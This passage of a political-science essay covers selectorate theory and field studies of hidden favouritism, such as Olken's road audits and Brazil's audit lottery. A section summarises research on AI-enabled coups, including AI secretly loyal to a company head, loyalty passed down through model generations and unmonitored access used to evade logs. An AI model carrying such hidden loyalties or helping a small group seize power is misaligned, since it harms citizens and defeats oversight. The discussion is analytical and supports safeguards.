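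Autocrats have other reasons to publish, such as attracting investors or meeting the conditions of an IMF loan. They may also tolerate some criticism because it helps them monitor their subordinates. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland cite studies which found that China's online censors allowed complaints about corrupt local government but deleted calls for protest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2009), argue that whether a threatened leader suppresses information or tries to appease the public depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Gilli and Li, in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (2021), show with a model that giving the selectorate more information can lead a dictator to make worse choices.

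All this concerns information for the public rather than for insiders. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland contrast their theory with one by Carles Boix and Milan Svolik, in which coups become less likely when members of the regime can see whether the leader is trying to grab more power. A ruler could give insiders that information privately and tell the public nothing. The dark red envelopes that carried Politburo minutes to the Central Committee served partly to keep insiders informed in this way.

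Even complete national statistics would not reveal a secret list of people who get flats first. A leader who wanted to frighten his rivals might do better to publish facts about their privileges, since this would make the public angry at them. The letters about special shops that *Pravda* printed in 1986 would fit this idea if Gorbachev was behind them, but nobody has shown that he was.

### Testing the theory

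No country publishes the size of its winning coalition (W), so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had to estimate it from political institutions. They scored W on a five-point scale using ratings of the type of regime, how a country chose its chief executive, and how freely groups could compete for power. They based S, the size of the selectorate, on how the country chose its legislature. They report that a larger W was associated with higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties and better public health, among many other things. Corruption was worse in countries with a small W and a large S.

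In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) reanalysed the data from the 2003 book and cast doubt on these results. They started from the strong correlation, about 0.8, between W and democracy, which means that countries with a high W are mostly democracies. If such countries also have healthier citizens, the cause might be the large coalition or something else about democracy, such as a free press. To separate the two, a researcher has to include both W and a democracy score in the same calculation.

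Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors thought they had controlled for democracy. But they first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then put only the unexplained remainder into the main calculation. This attributed to W everything it had in common with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out.

In the original results, a larger W went with higher government spending, as the theory requires, but after the correction it went with lower spending. Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone recalculated, 28 were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, which was more than four times the corrected figure. The three measures of private goods (black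 markets, construction and corruption) all lost their significance. A few other results held or became stronger, including those for trade and investment.

The data were also too coarse to test the most distinctive part of the theory. W could take only five values and S only three, and the book calls its own measures "crude and primitive". W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so the tests could not distinguish the effect of a small coalition from the effect of a strong loyalty norm. They therefore could not show whether a sham universal vote helps the leader by lowering W/S while W stays the same, as the theory predicts.

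The authors told Clarke and Stone privately that they had used only the remainder because democracy is itself partly a result of W. They have a point, because controlling for democracy can remove some of the effect that W has by making a country more democratic. But that did not justify presenting the results as if they had controlled for democracy. In a published reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) ran new tests to separate the effects of W from those of other elements of democracy.

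They later replaced the measure too. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, use ratings from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country's politics. The new W is the average of four components, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- how independent the election authority is
- how independent the opposition parties are
- how easily people can form a party and compete
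- how far succession is open, as opposed to hereditary or controlled by the army or a single party

This measure takes thousands of distinct values instead of five. Across 30 measures of what governments provide, it generally did better than eight common indicators of regime type, including among non-democracies alone. This comparison is a more demanding test than the original one because the rival indicators also capture much of what people mean by democracy.

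The 2022 article on unrealized threats also used the new measure to examine how coalitions change. Leaders tended to enlarge the coalition when conditions made a popular uprising likely and to shrink it when conditions made a coup likely. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. This makes sense if leaders act before an uprising or coup begins, but the test therefore depends on the researchers' estimates of what leaders feared.

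### Whether the concepts fit autocracies

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson call selectorate theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. They argue that the concepts of the selectorate and the winning coalition are of doubtful use in countries where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter, a problem that better statistics cannot fix. They also find the original measurements flawed, which casts doubt on the book's central claims about how long rulers survive. They think the theory's assumptions made the idea of a selectorate less useful than it had been in earlier studies of authoritarian politics.

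The Khrushchev case supports Hanson and Gallagher's first objection, since even with hindsight it is hard to say whose votes he needed. They had earlier tested the theory on a different group of countries, the "developmental states" of East Asia, in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (2012). South Korea and Taiwan grew very fast for decades under authoritarian governments, which is awkward for a theory that links small coalitions to corruption and poor growth. The theory predicts only average tendencies, so a few exceptions do not refute it, but these were large and long-lasting.

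The new measure does not resolve their first objection either, because it scores institutions rather than counting supporters. Experts can rate an election authority or an opposition party only on what they know about it. The Soviet Union was easy to rate because its single party ruled openly. A small ruling group that hid behind convincing elections and apparently independent parties could get a high score for W, and researchers would classify it as a large coalition.

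## What the models imply when machines replace officials

In the selectorate model a ruler needs a certain number of supporters, whatever they do for a living. In real governments many supporters matter because of their work. They collect taxes, command police or run power stations, and a ruler whom they stop obeying is soon in trouble. Several writers therefore argue that AI could let a much smaller group rule, and rule more secretly. The argument runs as follows:

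1. A ruler depends on people who administer, police and produce.
2. These people can refuse orders, leak them or defect to a rival, so the ruler has to keep enough of them content.
3. AI that does their work and obeys the ruler makes their refusal harmless.
4. The ruler can therefore drop them from the winning coalition.
5. With fewer people carrying out each order, fewer people know about it.

A ruler can have a better-kept secret without a smaller winning coalition, or the reverse. Suppose a president wants the tax office to spare 50 friendly companies. Each company's file passes through its own inspector, supervisor, clerk and auditor, so 200 officials have to ignore the favoritism. If software chooses which companies to inspect, the president needs only an exemption list and perhaps five people to write it, install it and keep quiet. But the winning coalition may be as large as before,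 because the president probably never needed those 200 officials to stay in office.

If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives the year is 0.99 raised to the number of people. That is about 13% for 200 people and 95% for five. Over ten years, the chance for five people falls to about 60%. These numbers are invented, and real people do not leak independently. About 2,000 officials received the Ukrainian cash envelopes, and the complaints stayed inside the party, but a single censor exposed the Polish censorship rules.

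Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler with fewer supporters to please spends less on public goods. Replacing officials with machines could therefore matter a great deal where the ruler needs officials' support to stay in power.

### Machines loyal to a leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Systems were far from this level when they wrote, in April 2025. They argue that such AI could help a small group take over a country in three main ways.

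The most direct method is to replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. The control is open because everybody knows whom the machines obey. Another scenario is closer to concealed control. An army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The public could read that the robots follow the law without learning that they would sometimes break it on one man's orders.

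AI could also be secretly loyal, and Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until a government bought the result, and no other human would have to know. In April 2025, this would have been very difficult to do in a prominent model without colleagues noticing, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was still basic and easy to discover. A president who replaced officials because he doubted their loyalty might end up with AI that secretly served its supplier, whom he had never thought to suspect, instead of him.

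The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to find loopholes in a constitution and to weaken checks on their power in ways they could plausibly deny. They could also hide things from auditors whose AI is weaker.

Forethought supports these claims with reasoning, invented scenarios and the history of coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. That history shows that people who seize power need cooperation. In the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He also draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups by what soldiers expect of one another. Soldiers want to avoid both a bloodbath and being on the losing side, so a minority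 can win by convincing the rest that it has already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the others did nothing in a crisis. But past coups cannot show what happens once machines can do the soldiers' work, which is the step in dispute.

Much of the report concerns open seizures of power, such as robots surrounding the White House, but a group that wants government to appear impartial would have more use for the gradual methods the report describes. Officials can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or blow the whistle, and a leader who replaces them with loyal AI removes these checks. Forethought is especially worried about this happening in bodies that restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. An automated commission might also look more neutral than one full of party appointees,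 which would make a hidden loyalty in it particularly useful to such a group.

### The comparison with oil states

A state might stop serving its citizens without anybody planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after people largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI produces most of the wealth, the state can tax that instead. If AI does the policing, the government need not worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI officials would take no bribes, build no power base and raise no objections of conscience, as long as the government really controls them.

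Citizens might at first like having machines replace officials. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less petty corruption and more efficient services, with elections continuing as usual. An investigator could therefore learn very little about who had set the system's aims from the fact that it treated people honestly. But the scenario is broader than control by a hidden elite, because politicians as well as voters could lose control of the important decisions, leaving no small group in charge. If the public were badly served, that would not be evidence that someone had planned it.

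The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Forethought extends the comparison to governments that might one day live on taxes from AI companies.

Oil states are a good comparison for a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers, but they offer no evidence about one who can do without officials and soldiers, which is the new part of the argument. A ruler with oil still needs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and has to keep them happy.

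Another explanation of how oil helps autocrats is that nobody can move an oil field. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reasons that the rich accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of reach of a government that taxes it. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, uses this reasoning to explain why the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian as they grew rich. He notes that people disagree about whether data and computing power are "the new oil". The answer may differ within the industry, since a data centre is about as hard to move as a refinery, but its owner can copy a trained model to another country.

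### Why rulers shared power

Von Knebel reviewed the literature on why elites gave other people the vote and found three main explanations:

- Economic growth reduced inequality, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution.
- Wars required mass armies and higher taxes, and people wanted political rights in return.
- Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain.

He thinks automation could weaken all of them. He also expects AI to help autocrats process information centrally, which Soviet planners never managed. He is less convinced by the theory that elites gave way because they feared armed revolt, since countries with many privately owned guns do not seem to be more democratic. His evidence comes from other people's historical studies, and he admits that democracy is too young and the samples too small for confident generalisations.

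Boix considered two possible futures. Under "quasi-automation", AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, while under full automation it replaces them too. He thought quasi-automation more probable, and in that case employers and governments would still depend on a large minority. Managers and professionals held 39% of American jobs in 2010, so a coalition drawn from them could be large. Boix relied on a 2017 forecast that computers would struggle most with specialist work and new ideas. That forecast now looks doubtful, and von Knebel points to AI's progress in designing chips and developing drugs.

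Boix has better data than the other writers, but his data are about employment. The share of working-age Americans in routine jobs, for example, fell from almost 45% in the mid-1980s to 31% in 2014. This shows whose work employers needed, not whose support a government needed. Boix is more hopeful than the others about rich democracies, where politicians who want to win elections have a reason to help people harmed by automation. He expects worse in poorer countries, which could lose factories to automated plants abroad while their governments acquire better tools for surveillance.

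Some recent formal models examine how rulers manage the public, so they give little direct support to the claim that a ruler could do without officials. Gomes (2026) models a government that stays in power by investing in digital surveillance. If the surveillance works well, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI, but if it works badly, harsher rule goes with falling output and welfare. In *Polarization by Design* (2025), elites who need majority approval use cheap AI persuasion to divide the public, although competition between two elites can reverse the effect. Their coalition stays large but costs less to win. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which automation and repression reinforce each other.

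### New people to depend on

AI systems depend on people who supply chips, electricity and updates, and on administrators with passwords, and these people can also refuse to cooperate. Suppose a security ministry has 1,000 officers, and an order fails if 200 of them refuse. The minister replaces 900 with software, so the order goes through even if all the remaining 100 refuse. But if any one of ten administrators can switch the software off, the minister needs all ten to cooperate. His coalition has shrunk from 801 people to ten, but each of the ten can block the order alone, which no officer could do before. If few other people understand the system, he cannot easily threaten to replace them, and in the selectorate model, leaders must give larger rewards to supporters who are hard to replace.

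After a major rebellion, China's Tang court used palace eunuchs to carry military orders quickly past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and according to a later history, they became more powerful than the chancellor. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI which sorts documents and drafts decisions could occupy the same position. The people who decide what the software retrieves and recommends may well have ambitions like the eunuchs', though no one has shown here that the software itself does.

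Niu also compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a country's government services became more digital, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. Niu suggests that capable administrations absorb failures before the public hears of them. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and the main result is only borderline statistically significant. The pattern could also arise because well-run services fail less often.

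China's AI industry may already be producing new insiders. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on autocracies that open up their economies, Kaire (2026) points out that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees the sector. The state promotes AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to Xi could give him an alternative base of support and weaken the established elites. That would change his coalition without necessarily shrinking it. Kaire does not think anyone knows yet how large this effect is.

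Even for surveillance and policing, control over existing systems is fairly spread out. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that developers, administrators and users all made choices that enabled authoritarian practices, and that fragmented systems made it harder to hold any of them accountable. So automation might leave many people involved but few who understand the whole arrangement. That would help conceal the arrangement, but the ruler would still depend on those people as much as before.

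### Logs and suppliers

Machines can keep records that officials do not. The Estonian files do not explain why Arnold Raud's promotion stalled in 1949, whereas an administrator who struck a name from an automated ranking would have to record the change somewhere. By contrast, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, argues that human conspirators leave paper trails, while AI could make their operations much harder to detect.

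Both can be right, because a log is useful only if someone outside the group can read it and nobody inside can switch it off. Forethought recommends logging and reviewing the use of powerful AI, but it also expects chief executives to demand unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that this reduces legal liability. The old tax office had a cruder safeguard, since the president could not erase two hundred people's memories of what they had done.

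AI might also refuse improper orders more reliably than officials do. Forethought wants developers to train it to obey the law and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. If this worked, AI could replace officials without removing the check they provide. But whoever controls the training could leave these behaviors out.

A ruler who replaces thousands of officials with AI from one company becomes dependent on a supplier he cannot replace, though he could have replaced any of the officials. The company could raise its prices, refuse to serve him or build in loyalty to its own chief executive. Forethought sees some protection in this dependence, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, but warns that a secret loyalty in a sole supplier's models would reach every ministry and the army. Buying from several companies would give each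 one less power over the ruler, but it would also involve more outsiders who might notice an exemption list.

He could avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on the government's own computers, but he would still need chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would in effect keep some foreigners indispensable by design.

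The machines may also serve a ruler badly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, observes that automated surveillance flags harmless people, giving them a grievance, and misses real opponents, who learn to organise where they are not monitored, so the ruler may feel safer than he is. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, predicting that autonomous AI will itself undermine authoritarian states and that the workers it makes redundant will grow disaffected. The prediction about workers is plausible, but the one about AI assumes that attempts to control such systems are futile, which is far from established.

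### Fewer insiders or different ones

If a government installs AI and dismisses half its officials, its coalition may have shrunk or only changed in membership, and payroll figures cannot show which.

| What to observe | If the coalition is shrinking | If its membership is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Favours to suppliers, developers and administrators | Nobody new receives what officials have lost | They receive contracts, posts and legal protection |
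| A quarrel with a technical insider | The ruler dismisses the person and the system keeps running | The ruler makes concessions, or the system stops |
| Power to alter or stop the system | Only the ruler's closest circle has it | People or firms outside that circle have it |
| Total spending on insiders | It falls | It goes to different people |
| Public spending as a share of revenue | It falls | It stays roughly the same |

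A quarrel is probably the most informative evidence, because it shows who can manage without whom, but it can be hard to interpret. China's treatment of independent technology entrepreneurs, for example, might mean that the leadership does not need them or that it fears coming to need them. The quality of public services is a poor substitute for the spending figures, since AI could make services cheaper and better while the ruler spends less on them.

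None of these observations would reveal the president's 50 friendly companies, because the favour does not depend on a smaller coalition. An investigator would need to find out how many people can see the exemption list, who can change it and whether any of them could safely refuse.

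## Field experiments and statistical studies of hidden favour

An investigator who cannot get an exemption list can still compare what officials reported with what happened. Economists have done this in thousands of villages, towns and schools, mostly to find stolen money. Soviet-era disclosures depended on a censor who copied papers or a politician who turned on his colleagues, so it is hard to know how typical they were. Researchers who pick places at random, or examine all of a country's land sales, can estimate how common a hidden favour is and whether an attempt to stop it worked.

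### Digging up village roads

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800 each. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured how much of that money went missing. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so Olken also built four short roads to measure normal losses. He compared the estimated costs with the villages' accounts and found that about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

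Before construction began, randomly chosen groups of villages were told that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect them, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Missing spending averaged 19% in these villages and 28% in the others. Olken calculated the effect in several ways and puts it at about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit apparently caused the reduction, because missing spending fell about as much in villages that the auditors had not yet visited when the engineers arrived.

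That still left almost a fifth of the money unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, mostly bad paperwork such as missing receipts or oral bids from suppliers. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, but that would hardly be enough to convict anyone. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

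In the result most relevant to concealed control, relatives of local officials in audited villages became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only about 30% of all households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but did not ask who had worked on it. Olken found no clear increase for villagers with many other social ties, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Both findings make it less likely that officials under scrutiny were only hiring people they trusted. He considers the results suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another. If auditors examine an AI system's scores but not its manual overrides, favours could move to the overrides in the same way.

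Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Project leaders had to explain their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head sent out the invitations. Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 more in each selected village. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by at most three percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Theft of wages fell much more than theft of materials, probably because workers wanted their own pay and had less reason to object to missing materials. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed all of them. Elsewhere, village elites could steer the forms to their supporters.

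### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government began choosing towns for audit by public lottery in 2003, and invited the press and political parties to watch the draw. The comptroller-general's office then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for a week or two. The projects they inspected were also drawn at random, and auditors needed a new order from head office to investigate anything else they came across. These rules made it harder for them to protect friends or target enemies. The office sent the findings to prosecutors and the town's council, and published them online.

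In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the timing of the lottery to study how voters react to audit reports. They compared 205 towns audited before the local elections of October 2004 with 168 audited afterwards, all with first-term mayors who could stand again. Voters in the second group had not seen the reports when they voted, so Ferraz and Finan could compare election results for mayors with equally bad records, depending on whether voters knew about those records.

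On average, the early audits made no clear difference to whether mayors were re-elected. But publicity lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points if the auditors had found two corrupt violations, and by almost 14 if they had found three. Local radio strengthened both the penalty for corruption and the reward for a clean report, which raised a mayor's chance by about 17 points in towns with a station. Ferraz and Finan also found no sign that politically powerful mayors received easier audits.

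One case they describe resembles concealed control more than ordinary theft does. The town of Caculé invited bids for a sports complex, but only from firms with at least R$100,000 in capital and a particular quality certificate. Both conditions sound prudent, but only one firm met them, and it had paid kickbacks to the mayor.

By February 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could therefore compare towns undergoing their first audit with towns audited before. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action about 20% more likely. News of audits also spread, and in towns with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

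Mismanagement did not improve, which suggests that mayors mainly changed the behaviour that could get them into legal trouble. Avis and his coauthors estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. They also tested whether mayors had merely learned to hide their corruption better and found no support for that. This is hard to rule out completely, though, because their measure counts only violations that auditors noticed. The holes dug in the road for Olken's study provided a more independent check.

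The Brazilian mayors could not predict when they would be audited. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where corruption fell after audits just before an election, but the reduction had disappeared by later rounds. They consider random selection an important difference between the two programmes.

The Brazilian audits seem to have had less effect on appointed officials than on elected ones. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior bureaucrats stayed in office even when auditors uncovered strong evidence of corruption. A hidden group that controlled appointments might therefore survive the exposure of a mayor who served it.

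### Uganda's school grants

Surveyors who visited 250 primary schools in Uganda found that in 1995 the average school received 24% of its government grant and the median school received nothing, as Reinikka and Svensson report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*. Local officials and politicians had taken most of the rest, and schools in poorer communities lost more. A World Bank analysis of who benefited from public spending had found it neutral. Official figures from the mid-1990s showed that the ministry released the grants regularly, but they could not show this bias because they recorded the money when it left the ministry.

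The government responded by publishing the monthly transfers to each district in newspapers, so that parents and teachers could ask where the money had gone. By 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant. To find out how much of the increase was due to the campaign, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant, and the share their schools received rose more.

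*Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (Hubbard, 2007) shows that much else changed at the same time as the campaign, which became a popular example of how publicity alone can defeat corruption. The government abolished school fees, and enrolment almost doubled. It also began paying each of 24 district grants into its own bank account instead of sending them as a single sum. Foreign donors made their aid conditional on better accounting.

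Hubbard reports that the share reaching schools with access to newspapers rose about 14 percentage points more than the share reaching schools without access. The average school's share rose almost 60 points. The campaign may also have helped schools without newspapers, for example by making officials nervous everywhere, but comparing schools cannot measure that. Reinikka and Svensson once estimated that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. They dropped the figure from later versions, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with its assumptions.

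Hubbard also calculated the amounts, using a slightly lower figure for the share that arrived in 1995.

| | 1995 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants due to schools, in Ugandan shillings | About 8 billion | 38.9 billion |
| Share that reached schools | 21.9% | 81.8% |
| Amount diverted | About 6 billion | About 7 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, the amount diverted had fallen by only 12%. The grants had grown so much that the people taking the money lost little of their income from them, even though they had lost most of their share. Without any safeguards, they would probably have taken far more.

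Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, reanalysed the data and tested whether free schooling, rather than the newspapers, could explain the result. They confirmed the core finding that the campaign had reduced diversion. They could confirm the increase in enrolment only with a more accurate measure from Reinikka and Svensson's later work, and they could not support the claim that pupils had learned more.

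### Cheap land for leaders' relatives

Accounts can be in order even when officials have shown favouritism. If a city sells land cheaply to a minister's cousin, the city records the agreed price, the cousin pays it and no money is missing. To detect the favour, an investigator has to compare that price with what other buyers paid for similar land.

In *Busting the “Princelings”*, Chen and Kung (2019) examined more than a million land sales in China between 2004 and 2016. "Princelings" are relatives of senior leaders, here Politburo members. Local governments were the only sellers, and they had to report each sale to a national website. Chen and Kung used online sources to identify firms with ties to princelings, then looked up what those firms had paid.

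Connected firms might buy worse land or buy in cheaper cities, so Chen and Kung compared sales of land for the same use in the same city and year. They also adjusted for the month, the buyer's industry and size, state ownership, the quality and size of the plot, and the method of sale. Their strictest comparison used only plots within 500 metres of one that a princeling firm had bought. In that comparison, a connection lowered the natural logarithm of the price by 0.844, which means connected firms paid about 43% (e^−0.844) of what others paid, a discount of 57%.

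Other patterns in the data suggest political favour. Ties to the Politburo's Standing Committee, its most powerful members, brought a further discount of 17–20 percentage points, according to a South China Morning Post article about the research. The provincial party secretaries who provided the discounts were 23.4% more likely to win promotion to national leadership. The discount then shrank after Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption began in 2012. An overlooked defect in the land would explain the smaller discount only if princeling firms began to buy better plots at the same time.

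The data contained serious errors. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that 388,903 of the 1,208,621 rows were identical to others except for the transaction number. Over half of the rows for princeling firms matched at least one other row in this way. Some of these matches were separate, identical plots, but others recorded a single sale twice. Chen and Kung had also mislabelled a measure of area in a separate analysis of how much land firms bought. Removing the copies barely changed the discount. It was 55.3% in the strictest comparison and still fell by about 14 percentage points after 2012.

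The evidence of favouritism is strong, but it consists only of prices. The main comparison did not adjust for how densely a buyer was allowed to build, which can greatly affect land value. The discount also did not clearly depend on whether the firm's patron had retired. This does not refute the political explanation, because retired Chinese leaders often keep their influence, but a sharp drop in the discount on retirement would have supported it better. Sale prices also cannot show whether anybody asked for the discount or a local official offered it in the hope of promotion.

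Ownership can also hide favours. Politically connected companies listed on China's stock exchanges paid ordinary prices for land bought through their headquarters, but their subsidiaries received substantial discounts. Anyone who checked only the parent companies would have concluded that the market was fair.

### A president's health and his friends' shares

Investors sometimes reveal what they think a political connection is worth. Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and his children and friends owned large companies. Between 1995 and 1997, six rumours about his health reached the Jakarta stock exchange. If these companies depended on his protection, their shares should have fallen more than those of other companies when the rumours spread.

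Fisman, in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, tested this on 79 firms. A Jakarta consultancy had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections, and Fisman gave each firm its group's rating. The more dependent firms did worse in all six episodes, and the gap was wider when the whole market fell further, presumably because investors took the rumour more seriously.

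Suharto stayed in office after each rumour, so Fisman had to extrapolate. Bankers told him the market would probably drop by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. Fisman estimated that each step up the dependence scale lowers a firm's share return by 0.19 percentage points, plus 0.28 points for every 1% fall in the market. A 20% fall would therefore lower returns by 5.8 points per step. The most dependent firms are four steps above the least dependent, so their shares would have done about 23 points worse.

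Fisman removed the effect of wider movements in Asian markets from his measure of how serious each rumour was. Adjusting for the firms' size, debt and industry did not change the main result. A share that nobody trades shows no loss, however bad the news, so he also repeated the analysis using only shares that had changed hands during each episode. The estimate changed only slightly.

The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size, because the 23 points depend on the bankers' guess and on a far larger shock than any in the data. The method also works only for connections people already know about. Consultants could rate these firms because Suharto's friendships were well known in Jakarta. A secret contract with an obscure company would not have affected its share price in the same way, because investors would not have known it had anything to lose.

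Chen and Kung likewise needed a list of suspects to begin, because no published formula set the price of a plot of land. The imaginary housing office does publish its formula, so its auditor can identify the 400 unexplained tenants without knowing whose friends they are, and then look for what they have in common.

### Auditing an automated office

Automation can prevent some favouritism by giving officials fewer chances to handle money. In Uganda, software that paid each school directly would have bypassed the district officials who took most of the grants. But people still set the rules that a payment system follows. A group that could secretly change those rules, or add names to the database without any checks, might find it easier to use such a system than to work through many village officials who each wanted a share of the money.

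Random selection should work at least as well for automated decisions as for roads. An auditor can pick cases at random after the housing office has decided them, when it is too late for the office to handle them with special care. If the office uses a fixed formula, she can also recalculate the scores of all 1,000 successful applicants in seconds, whereas nobody could inspect 1,000 roads that quickly.

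Recalculation would not catch false data. Instead of using a secret code, officials could record their friends as seriously ill and let the formula give them the extra points, and every score would still match the published rule. To find these cases, the auditor has to check the facts in person, as Olken's engineers did, perhaps by visiting a random 100 of the 1,000 tenants. Random checks are much better at finding a widespread practice than a handful of favours. If officials falsified 50 records, she has a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one of them, but if they falsified only five, her chance is about 41%.

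The auditor also has to be outside the chain of command. The deputy mayor picks the housing office's auditor, but Brazilian mayors could not choose their auditors, which projects were inspected or who received the report.

The auditor also needs records of individual cases, as Uganda's national totals showed. Publishing those records lets others check her work. Manso could find the duplicate land sales because Chen and Kung had released their data, but could not tell exactly how many of them were errors because the files lacked addresses. Housing records contain medical details, so a city could not simply put them online, but it could give a second auditor confidential access.

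Most of this research concerns theft, which creates a discrepancy between two quantities, such as the gravel a village paid for and the gravel in its road. The housing council's extra points for ten years in "essential administration" would create no such discrepancy. The auditor could still compare applicants with and without those ten years who are equally ill, equally overcrowded and have waited equally long, and measure how much advantage the category gives. Chen and Kung made essentially the same comparison with neighbouring plots.

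She might find an enormous advantage that is legal. The Brazilian results are less encouraging in that case, because most of the estimated fall in corruption came from fear of legal consequences, which a lawful favour would not bring. Voters could still punish the council, but they would first need to learn who had proposed the category and whom it was meant to help.

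## Documented cases in deployed systems

No field experiment has tested whether a government secretly programs its software to favour a particular group. The evidence from deployed systems consists of a few scandals, most of which came to light because an insider disclosed them or the software behaved in an obviously strange way. The best documented cases of secret favouritism come from social media companies. In the government cases, either the software was not designed to benefit a small group or, as in Albania, people allegedly granted the favours without using the software.

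### Albania's incorruptible minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actor. Diella would oversee public tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission", in the words of Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

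Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the public services portal. It was still a chatbot in February 2026, when an IT expert told Shehu (2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*) that there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own. Rama said in November 2026 that work on a new procurement system was about to start. Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). The economy minister hopes to have AI in public procurement by autumn 2027 (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). Diella therefore seems not to have judged a tender yet.

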